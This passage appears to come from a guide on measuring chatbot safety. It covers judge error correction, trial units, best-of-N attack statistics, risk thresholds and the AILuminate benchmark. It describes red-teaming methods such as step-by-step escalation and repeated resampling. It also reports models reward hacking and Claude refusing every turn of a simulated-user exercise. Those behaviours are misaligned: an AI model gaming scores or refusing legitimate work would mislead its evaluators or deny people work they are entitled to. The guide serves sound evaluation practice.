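All the kappas in the table measure agreement with one annotator's labels. Wan and colleagues call these labels a reference rather than ground truth, and another annotator might have ranked the judges differently. The annotator wrote the criterion after a pilot round and kept it fixed. A response about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it supplied steps, even if they wouldn't work. Fake news had to be believable enough to cause harm.

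Even with a written criterion, a judge needs to know the subject. Someone with programming experience can tell whether a piece of code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The pharmacy chatbot's testers would have a similar problem if they didn't know which medicines require a prescription.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a formula for the effect of these errors when there is one response per request:

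$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true failure rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable outputs it flags by mistake. 𝔼[ASR] is the average attack success rate the test would give over many repetitions. The first term comes from the failures the judge catches, and the second from its false alarms.

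*Comparison requires valid measurement* illustrates the formula with two systems that both fail 50% of the time. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how far its errors shift the measured rate, or in which direction. Those figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Out of 1,000 outputs from the first system, it flags 380 of the 500 failures and 80 of the 500 acceptable outputs, for a total of 460. For the second, it flags 450 failures and 150 acceptable outputs, for a total of 600.

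The paper also cites real cases, including a study in which two different judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful. They rarely made this error with other models.

Error rates can also depend on the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on responses from four models under five attacks, and concluded that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The researchers collected labels only for responses that another automated judge had flagged, so most plain refusals were absent. The result therefore describes difficult cases and probably understates how well the judges would do on all the outputs of a test. It also can't show how many failures were missed by the judge that did the flagging.

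The study does identify a serious problem with attacks that generate many responses and count as successful if any one is judged harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. If an attacker gets 100 harmless responses to one request, there is a 63% chance that the judge will flag at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

### When failures are rare

False alarms matter most when a system seldom fails. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot breaks its policy in 0.1% of responses, and the judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable responses. The formula gives

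$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999 = 0.01089$$

or about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. In a test of 100,000 responses, the judge would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 acceptable responses, so only about one flag in twelve would be real.

The measured rate would also barely change if the system improved. If the developers halved the number of failures, the measured rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%. If they eliminated failures, it would still be 1%.

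### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the pharmacy, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

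The correction is useless if TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge then flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often and the formula divides by zero. If the two rates are close, a small error in either one causes a large error in the corrected result.

When failures are rare, even a good judge can leave the corrected failure rate unreliable, because the pharmacy has to estimate the FPR from labelled examples. Among 1,000 acceptable responses, a judge with a true FPR of 1% could easily flag 7 or 13 instead of 10. Flagging 7 would give a corrected failure rate of 0.44%, more than four times the true rate, and flagging 13 would give −0.24%, which is impossible. The correction is right on average, but here its uncertainty is larger than the failure rate the pharmacy wants to measure.

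Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. They also work out when ignoring the judge and using the same number of human labels on a random sample of outputs would give a more precise estimate. By their formula, even with unlimited judge labels, a judge that correctly labels 90% of failures and 90% of acceptable outputs helps only if the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. A judge that correctly labels 99% of each helps only if the rate is above about 1%. When they tested seven judges on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, human labels alone were more precise in every case, though a judge did better on an easier benchmark.

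If the tester only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit, they can correct the limit instead of the result. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. With the pharmacy's judge, a true limit of 1% becomes 1.89%. The paper then lowers the converted limit to allow for uncertainty in the test and in the judge's error rates, so that an unsafe system is unlikely to pass.

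### Validating a judge for each system

To estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, testers need a sample of outputs from the tested system under the same attacks. People who can't see the judge's verdicts label each output using the failure criterion. The TPR is the share of outputs they labeled as failures that the judge flagged, and the FPR is the share they labeled as acceptable that it flagged. The sample must include outputs the judge didn't flag, or it will contain none of the failures the judge missed.

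A random sample of 1,000 pharmacy responses would contain about one failure, far too few to estimate the TPR. The testers can add failures they found in earlier exploratory work. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. But if the testers found those failures with the same judge, its TPR will look perfect. Failures that people noticed may also be easier for the judge to catch than the rest.

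Validating the judge on one system and using the same error rates for another saves money but is risky. Wan and colleagues' counts imply that the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses but only 10 of Llama 3's 26. Applying the correction with error rates pooled across both models would give harmful response rates of 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, when the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. The correction would widen the gap between the models and rank them in the wrong order.

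Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal in a test of answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and no correction can make up for that.

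Fiedler recommends that researchers report the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when the true and false positive rates are close together or when the difference between them varies across models. In a maths test, these checks looked favourable, but correcting scores with shared error rates still produced a false difference between two nearly equal models. Passing the checks therefore does not justify sharing error rates, and validating the judge separately on each system is safer when two systems score almost the same.

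### When people should review every flagged output

When failures are rare, it is often better to have people check every response the judge flags. In the pharmacy example, they would read 1,089 of the 100,000 responses. If the reviewers apply the criterion correctly, they will discard the 999 false alarms and keep 90 real failures, a rate of 0.09%. Dividing by the TPR of 90% then gives the true rate of 0.1%. This method is much less sensitive to error than the full correction. If the testers wrongly believed that the TPR was 80%, they would still get 0.11%.

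The method needs a judge that misses few failures, and false alarms matter less because people will remove them. In Wan and colleagues' data, reading only the 65 responses flagged by Llama Guard 3 would have uncovered 45 of the 48 harmful ones, while reading only the 58 flagged by OpenAI Moderation would have uncovered 13. A tester who plans to review every flag should therefore set a low cutoff, which catches more failures but requires more reading. If failures are common and there are tens of thousands of flags, reviewing a random sample of them makes more sense.

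Reviewing flagged responses can't reveal failures the judge missed. In the pharmacy test, 10 failures remain among the 98,911 responses the judge passed, and a random check of 1,000 of them would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. The testers will learn more by checking unflagged responses where they have reason to expect misses, such as those with doses written in words or in another language.

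## What counts as one trial and how many attempts an attacker gets

Even with a perfect judge, the same chatbot has several failure rates, because testers can count responses, prompts, conversations, campaigns or users. Suppose the pharmacy reviews a week of its chatbot's traffic, with 50,000 responses in 10,000 conversations with 5,000 customers. It finds 60 failures, spread over 40 conversations with 25 customers. In the same week, the test team sends the chatbot 200 prompts, five times each, and 8 of the prompts produce at least one failure. The team also hires 20 people to spend a day each trying to get a personal dose out of the chatbot, and 3 succeed.

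| Unit | Failures | Rate | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 60 of 50,000 | 0.12% | How many bad answers does the chatbot give per 1,000 messages? |
| Prompt | 8 of 200 | 4% | What share of the test requests can produce a failure within five tries? |
| Conversation | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | How often does a conversation contain a failure? |
| Campaign | 3 of 20 | 15% | How likely is a determined person to succeed in a day? |
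| User | 25 of 5,000 | 0.5% | What share of customers meet a failure in a week? |

All five rates are correct, and the highest is 125 times the lowest. The pharmacy would use the rate per response to estimate how many bad answers its staff will have to correct. A regulator worried about injured patients would care more about the rate per user. That rate is meaningful only for a stated period, since more customers will encounter a failure in a month than in a week. The rate per campaign matters most when one success is enough to do the damage, for example because the attacker can publish the system's output.

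### Results that readers can't convert

A reader usually can't work out one of these rates from another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023. A model card, or system card, is a developer's published account of a model and its tests. Anthropic had set aside 328 harmful prompts for the test, and Claude 2's responses to four of them scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.33% and 3.09%.

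But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20, for a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. As Kaur points out, users receive responses rather than prompts, so a claim about deployment depends on the missing count. The card reports that about half of the sampled responses failed in one of the four cases. Failures can therefore cluster on particular prompts, so it isn't safe to assume that each flagged prompt produced only one harmful response.

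*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) has the opposite gap. It reports how many of 50 requests each system refused in each of three separate runs, but not which requests a system refused more than once. If a system refused 40 requests in every run, a user with three tries would get answers to 10 requests if it answered the same 10 each time, or 30 if it answered a different 10 each time.

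Testers can avoid both problems by recording every response with the prompt that produced it. Kaur recommends publishing the unit, the number of independent trials, the number of failures counted in that unit, and the number of responses sampled per prompt. Developers already have this information when they run a test. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both failures and trials.

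### Conversations

A chatbot can answer the first message in a conversation well and still fail on a later one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published on 13 November, gives recommendations based on the company's own testing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company warns that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating their requests step by step. In one of Anthropic's examples, according to the newspaper Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The individual questions may look harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

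Anthropic counts each conversation as one trial. One model plays the user and responds to the tested model, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. In one of its system cards, Anthropic lists single-turn and multi-turn tests under separate headings, which helps readers distinguish the two units.

Under that rule, a longer conversation has more chances to fail. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, 1% of one-turn conversations and 6.8% of seven-turn conversations would fail. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, measures failure in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. A simulated user holds 1,300 conversations with the chatbot at each length, and a judge gives each conversation a single label. If the failure rate rose from 1% at one turn to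 7% at seven, the extra responses alone could explain the increase. A rise to 20% would suggest that the chatbot becomes easier to mislead as the conversation goes on. The judge also notes which responses were unsafe, so testers can check when the failures occur.

Many tests send one message with an obvious concern, but *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) discusses users whose risk becomes apparent only when several signs are taken together. In the study it describes, experts set the latest turn by which an assistant should intervene. An assistant that misses this deadline fails even if each of its replies would look acceptable alone. The researchers also gave three assistants the same user messages separately, combined into one prompt, or spread over a five-turn conversation. This design is useful because any difference in results between the combined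 prompt and the conversation must come from the format, not from what the user disclosed.

### Campaigns

A skilled attacker uses each reply to decide what to send next. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages this way has run only one trial, because the messages depend on one another. A second trial has to restart the procedure with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

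Counting messages instead of campaigns makes a system look much safer. If each of the pharmacy's 20 hired testers sends 100 messages and 3 of them each get a dose once, the chatbot has failed on 3 of 2,000 messages, or 0.15%, but in 3 of 20 campaigns, or 15%. Kaur considers this substitution the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the statistics in their own favour. Counting campaigns is correct but leaves only 20 trials, and 3 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 3% to 38%. Hiring more testers is expensive.

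### The chance of at least one success

Simple repetition is much easier to analyse than a campaign in which the attacker learns. Suppose the attacker sends the same request again and again, and each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one success is

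$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but 37% of attackers who make that many never succeed, while some others succeed more than once.

An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the attempt budget, which is the number of tries testers assume an attacker gets at one goal. If the pharmacy wants an attacker with 100 tries to have at most a 1% chance of success, its chatbot can fail on only about 0.01% of single attempts. Locking an account after a few suspicious requests would reduce the budget, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

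The formula is accurate only if the attempts are independent. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same message, repeating the message achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

Published figures can leave it unclear how attempts were combined. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan of how well models resist disguised malicious instructions. It gives the "probability of compromise across 15 different attacks" for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as 94.3%. This could mean that an average attack worked 94.3% of the time, or that at least one of the 15 worked in 94.3% of cases. Under the second reading, if the attacks were independent and equally effective, each would have worked only about 17% of the time.

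### Why an average can mislead

So far *p* has been the same for every prompt. In practice, a chatbot may be almost certain to refuse one request and quite likely to answer another, so the average *p* is a poor guide to what repeated attempts will achieve. For example, three invented chatbots are each tested on 100 harmful prompts, and all three fail on 1% of single attempts.

| Chatbot | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
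|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every prompt has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| B: 10 prompts have a 10% chance, the rest never work | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| C: 1 prompt always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each percentage is the share of the 100 prompts on which an attacker can expect at least one success. A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish the chatbots, although an attacker who keeps trying can eventually succeed on almost every prompt with A and on only one with C. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives A's figures for all three chatbots. Those are the highest figures possible for that average, so this mistake exaggerates the risk whenever prompts differ in their success rates. The opposite mistake is to understate the risk by assuming that a low average on single attempts will stay low over repeated attempts.

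*Comparison requires valid measurement* found this effect in real models. It tested 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models, sampling 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings that control how the software picks tokens. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 tries the small chances added up, so more prompts succeeded at least once.

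### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

The same paper examines a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack method on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 0.31 for an older one. They concluded that the new method was more effective.

The new method's rate of 0.89 comes from sampling 392 responses per prompt, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge decided whether it was a success. The older method's rate of 0.31 comes from one response per prompt. So the first rate measures roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the second measures how often a single response does. By the formula, any prompt with at least a 1% chance of success per attempt has at least a 98% chance of succeeding within 392 attempts. The Microsoft researchers liken the comparison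 to a medical trial that reports survival after two years for patients on a new drug and after three years for everyone else.

The new method may still be better. Huang's team could have checked by giving each method 392 attempts. The older method produces 500 successive versions of each prompt, and the team had used only the last.

The Microsoft team then tested how often an attacker could succeed without a jailbreak. They sent the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for their comparison of 17 jailbreaks, unmodified, to the smaller Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study. With 50 responses per prompt, they succeeded on 83% of the prompts, compared with the 31% that Chu's team had reported with one response per prompt. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had scored 88% on the same model, with about 50 attempts per prompt, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

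The 83% is a poor measure of the danger posed by Llama 2, because many of the 160 prompts don't ask for anything the policies prohibit, the team used a high temperature (2.0), and a judge's false alarms accumulate over 50 responses. The team's judge also differed from Chu's, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. But the experiment does show that an attack's high success rate over 50 attempts may come mostly from repetition. The researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and allows it several attempts should show that it beats plain resampling with the same number of attempts.

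The same name can refer to different measures. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one variant of an attack achieves, while others use it for the success rate of the best variant. If an attack has three variants that each achieve 30 of 100 goals, with no overlap, Top-1 is 90% under the first definition and 30% under the second.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

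Testing every prompt a thousand times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the result from about a hundred attempts per prompt. ("Best of N" means that an attacker makes N attempts and needs only one to succeed.)

Estimating *p* separately for each prompt and applying the formula is unreliable for prompts that rarely succeed. If a prompt works 0.2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that it will fail in all 100 test attempts. The tester will then estimate *p* as zero and predict that the prompt will never work, even though it has an 86% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts.

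The method, called SABER, instead estimates how *p* varies across the whole set of prompts. It assumes that the values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and finds the curve that best fits the number of successes on each prompt. Even a prompt with no successes in the test can then have a small chance of working. The version that performed best in most cases starts from the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in *n* attempts and predicts the share for a larger number, *N*:

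$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{b}$$

The exponent *b* comes from the fitted curve. It is small when many prompts have a very low chance of success on each attempt, so extra attempts help the attacker only slowly. Suppose 60% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts and *b* is 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining 40% by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.4. That leaves about 16% of prompts unsuccessful, for a predicted success rate of about 84%.

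Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts and compared it with the actual rate. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the prompt-by-prompt approach. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. Three such estimates, based on 200 attempts per request, were 466, 382 and 197, while the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

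The results also show that a test with one attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the other on 75%, according to the same judge.

SABER underestimated the attack success rate in nine of the twelve combinations, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than overestimating it. Every true success rate at 1,000 attempts was above 70%, so the study gives little evidence about systems that almost never fail, where developers would most like to avoid running thousands of tests. The fitted curve applies only to the chosen requests, attack, model and judge, and may change if any of them changes. SABER also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

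### Runs that are neither a pass nor a failure

Some runs don't produce a usable result. Suppose the pharmacy runs 1,000 trials, of which 900 pass, 20 fail and 80 end when the server crashes. Counting the crashes as passes gives a failure rate of 2%, leaving them out gives 2.2%, and counting them as failures gives 10%. Leaving them out is reasonable if the crashes have nothing to do with the chatbot's answers. But if long answers are more likely both to contain a dose and to crash the server, leaving the crashes out will understate the failure rate. The tester should decide how to treat such runs before seeing the results, and report how many there were.

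Testers must also decide how to count empty outputs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* mentions that Huang's judge wrongly counted some responses as successful attacks when they contained only a special marker and no text. Huang and colleagues filtered these responses out. But if the pharmacy's customers would see the same blank reply, it is a real output and belongs in the total as a response with no dose. If the blank reply comes from a fault in the test software, the run is invalid.

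A fault in a simulated user can invalidate an entire test. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Opus 5 was supposed to play a person whom another system tries to persuade, on topics such as whether anti-ageing therapies should be available even if they are expensive. Claude refused and returned no text on any of the 672 turns. When the researchers repeated five of the requests separately, it refused all five. A simulated attacker that did this in a safety test would produce no failures, and a tester who looked only at the totals might conclude that the system was safe.

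Cheating is harder to classify because the run finishes and may receive a high score. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without doing the assigned task. According to UA.News, Gray Swan measured how often models did this across 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Discarding every such run would leave more than 99% of Astra's results but only 37% of Gemini's, probably from the tasks where Gemini found no shortcut, so the two scores would no longer cover the same test.

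How to count a run in which the model cheats depends on what the test is for. If the test is for cheating, the run is a failure. If the test is for whether the model can do a difficult job, the run is inconclusive, because the model may never have tried to do the job without cheating.

How a tester counts cheating can change a result considerably. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as a failure, 70% if it counts as a success, and 57% if the tester leaves those runs out.

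## Choosing the failure rate that is still acceptable

Once testers have defined a failure and a trial, someone has to decide how often the system may fail. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it writes the figure down. Even so, any figure above zero can sound callous.

### From tolerated harm to a failure rate

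The acceptable rate depends on how much damage a failure does (severity), how many chances the system has to fail (exposure), and how much damage people are willing to put up with (tolerance). Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, and its developer will tolerate an average of one severe failure a week. The chatbot holds 70 million conversations in a week, so the highest acceptable failure rate is

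$$\frac{1}{70{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 1.4 in 100 million conversations.

Severity determines whether one failure a week is a sensible tolerance. If one severe failure in 500 leads to a serious injury, the developer is accepting about one injury every ten years. If one in five does, the developer is accepting an injury every five weeks and probably needs a much lower limit.

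Most users never ask for anything forbidden. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, the chatbot receives 7,000 of them a week, and the tolerable failure rate per request is 1 in 7,000, or about 1.4 in 10,000. In general,

$$\text{tolerable rate per request} = \frac{\text{tolerated failures per week}}{\text{conversations per week} \times \text{share that ask}}$$

The rate per request is more useful to a red team, which sends harmful requests rather than waiting for them in ordinary traffic. The rate assumes that a conversation with a harmful request contains only one, and that the chatbot fails only in response to such requests. The pharmacy chatbot broke the second assumption when it recommended a double dose to a customer who had only asked about closing time. A developer who expects this has to reserve part of the weekly allowance of failures for ordinary conversations.

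The tolerance is also an average. If failures are independent, a chatbot exactly at the limit will have no failures in about 37% of weeks and two or more in about 26%, so two failures in one week don't prove that it has exceeded the limit. And if traffic doubles, the tolerable rate halves, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Whoever sets a limit must also state which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, for which regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the previous total of 90. Similarly, if a developer tolerates one severe failure a week across twelve kinds of harm, each kind can account for only part of that total.

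Limiting only the total number of failures can be unfair to the users of small services. The pharmacy chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a week. If the chain also tolerated one severe failure a week, its chatbot could fail in 1 conversation in 10,000, a rate 7,000 times higher than the large chatbot's. It therefore makes sense to limit both the total and the risk to each user. Regulators in other industries often set separate limits for an individual's risk of death and for accidents that kill several people at once.

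### How strong the evidence has to be

The exposure calculation gives a limit, but not how confident a developer must be that the system meets it. Kaur derives a rule for this from the losses caused by releasing a dangerous system and by needlessly delaying an acceptable one. In the rule, *L* is the first loss divided by the second. *O*₀ is the prior odds of danger, or the probability that the system is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable, both estimated before the test.

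Releasing the system is the better choice if the odds of danger after the test are no higher than 1/*L*. A test result changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that result from a dangerous system divided by the probability of getting it from an acceptable one. For the system to qualify for release, the likelihood ratio can be at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L \times O_0}$$

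In Kaur's example, a regulator considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a delay and thinks the system is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable. Then *L* is 100, *O*₀ is 1 and τ is 0.01. To justify release, the test result must be at least 100 times as likely to come from an acceptable system as from a dangerous one. A result that just meets this threshold leaves the odds of danger at 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. Releasing and delaying then have equal expected losses, because the dangerous outcome is 100 times as bad but 100 times less likely.

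The prior odds affect τ as much as the losses do. If earlier red teaming had raised the odds of danger to 4 to 1, τ would fall to 0.0025 and the evidence would have to be four times as strong. If the regulator started with odds of 1 to 200, τ would be 2, and the rule would permit release without any test. A developer who is too optimistic about its own system can use the rule to justify skipping the test. The developer may also underestimate *L*, because it bears most of the loss from a delay while other people suffer much of the harm from a dangerous release.

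Kaur's method compares two failure rates, one for a dangerous system and one for an acceptable system. Its threshold, τ, sets how strongly the evidence must favour the acceptable rate, so a τ of 0.01 doesn't mean that the system may fail 1% of the time. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no failures needs at least 915 trials to reach a τ of 0.01. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs at least 92,097. The exposure calculation can supply the two rates.

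### Absolute limits and zero tolerance

A limit of 1.4 failures in 10,000 harmful requests is absolute, because it does not depend on how other systems perform. It relates directly to the number of failures the public will experience. It may also be stricter than any available system can meet, in which case the developer has to improve the system, restrict its use or keep it off the market.

For some harms, such as the sexual exploitation of children, people may reject any limit above zero. No number of trials without a failure can show that the failure rate is exactly zero, so in practice "zero tolerance" usually has to mean that the testers observed no failures. Because a small test can easily miss a rare failure, this rule favours the company that tests least unless it also sets the number of trials.

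Zero tolerance works better as a rule for responding to failures than as a limit on the failure rate. A company can commit to investigating and fixing every failure of a certain kind, including those found in a test the system passed, and still use a numerical limit to decide how much testing the system needs before release.

### AILuminate, a threshold relative to other systems

Another approach is to compare a system with its competitors. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that does this. The engineering consortium MLCommons developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that supports AI testing tools. One aim of the benchmark is to give people without technical training a single grade that helps them decide whether to release, buy or permit a chatbot.

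AILuminate covers twelve hazard categories. Five are physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, and users of the standard can leave them out where they aren't relevant.

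The benchmark has 24,000 English prompts, split equally between a practice set for developers and a confidential set for official grades, with 1,000 prompts per category in each set. Some prompts imitate a user who asks openly for harmful material, and others a user who knows a little about safeguards and offers a misleading excuse. The test sends each prompt as a separate one-message conversation. It doesn't include skilled attackers who adapt to the system's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues write that such attackers would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses.

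The score is the percentage of responses that violate the written standard. Most grades depend on how that score compares with a reference score. To set the reference, the benchmark takes the two best-performing "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, so that many people can obtain and run them. It uses the worse of their two scores, so at least two accessible systems earn a grade of Good or better.

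The last column below shows what the grades would require if the reference system gave 240 violating responses to the 12,000 official prompts, an invented rate of 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
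| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

Only the top grade has an absolute limit, and even that is too lenient for the large chatbot in the earlier example. With 7,000 forbidden requests a week, a 0.1% failure rate would produce about seven severe failures, not one. The overall grade also weights every violation equally, so twelve sets of weapons instructions would count the same as twelve pieces of legal advice without a disclaimer. The difference would show up only in the separate grades for each category.

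The written standard may not suit a particular product either. AILuminate accepts medical advice if the response includes a suitable disclaimer, and its annotators don't check whether the advice is accurate. The pharmacy's policy forbids giving personal doses even with a warning, so a chatbot could do well on AILuminate and still break that policy often.

An ensemble of language models judges the responses, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the exact models and the method for combining their verdicts secret so that developers can't build a system around them. It trained some of the judges on responses that three people had labelled, using the majority label as the correct one. It also designed the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, even though this causes many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on a system's score from the ensemble's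 error rates, and acknowledge that these bounds can span more than one grade.

They argue that false alarms have little effect on the grades because the reference system's score contains the same bias, but this is only partly true. Suppose the reference system really fails 0.5% of the time and another system fails 2% of the time, four times as often. With the judge from the pharmacy example (90% of failures caught, 1% false alarms), the measured rates would be 1.4% and 2.8%. The second system would appear less than twice as bad and receive a Fair instead of a Poor. Even a perfect system would miss an Excellent, because the judge would wrongly flag about 120 of its 12,000 responses. The judge's errors may also differ between systems, as the studies of judges found.

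MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists no systems as Excellent, four as Very Good, eight as Good, two as Fair and one as Poor in its first results, which cover models from late 2024. Two Mistral models received a Fair on their own and a Good when a filter checked their output, so the grade applies to the whole system rather than the model alone. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned a Good or Very Good under normal use, but safety fell for every model tested with prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

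In mid-2026, MLCommons still described its main benchmark as Safety v1.0, alongside a draft Jailbreak v0.5 that measures how much safety declines under attack. The numbering is confusing because TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* had reported an earlier update called v1.1. Grades were available for English and French, but the Chinese version was still at v0.5.

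A relative threshold is practical because the best comparable systems have already met it. It also becomes stricter as they improve. If the reference rate fell from 2% to 1%, an unchanged system with a rate of 2% would drop from Good to Fair. But a Good rating means only that a system is about as safe as the reference, so some chatbots would receive a Good even if every available one were too dangerous for a children's hospital.

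### A second threshold for wrongful refusals

AILuminate counts only violating responses. A chatbot that refused every prompt would earn a grade of Excellent and meet any absolute limit on harmful answers. A safety test therefore needs a second threshold for how often the system refuses requests it should answer.

The exposure calculation also applies to wrongly blocked conversations. Of the large chatbot's 10 million daily conversations, 1,000 contain a forbidden request and the rest are harmless. Suppose a new filter blocks all 1,000 forbidden requests but also blocks 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It will wrongly block about 10,000 conversations a day, ten for every forbidden request it stops. A developer who can tolerate only 1,000 wrongful blocks a day needs to limit them to about 0.01% of harmless conversations.

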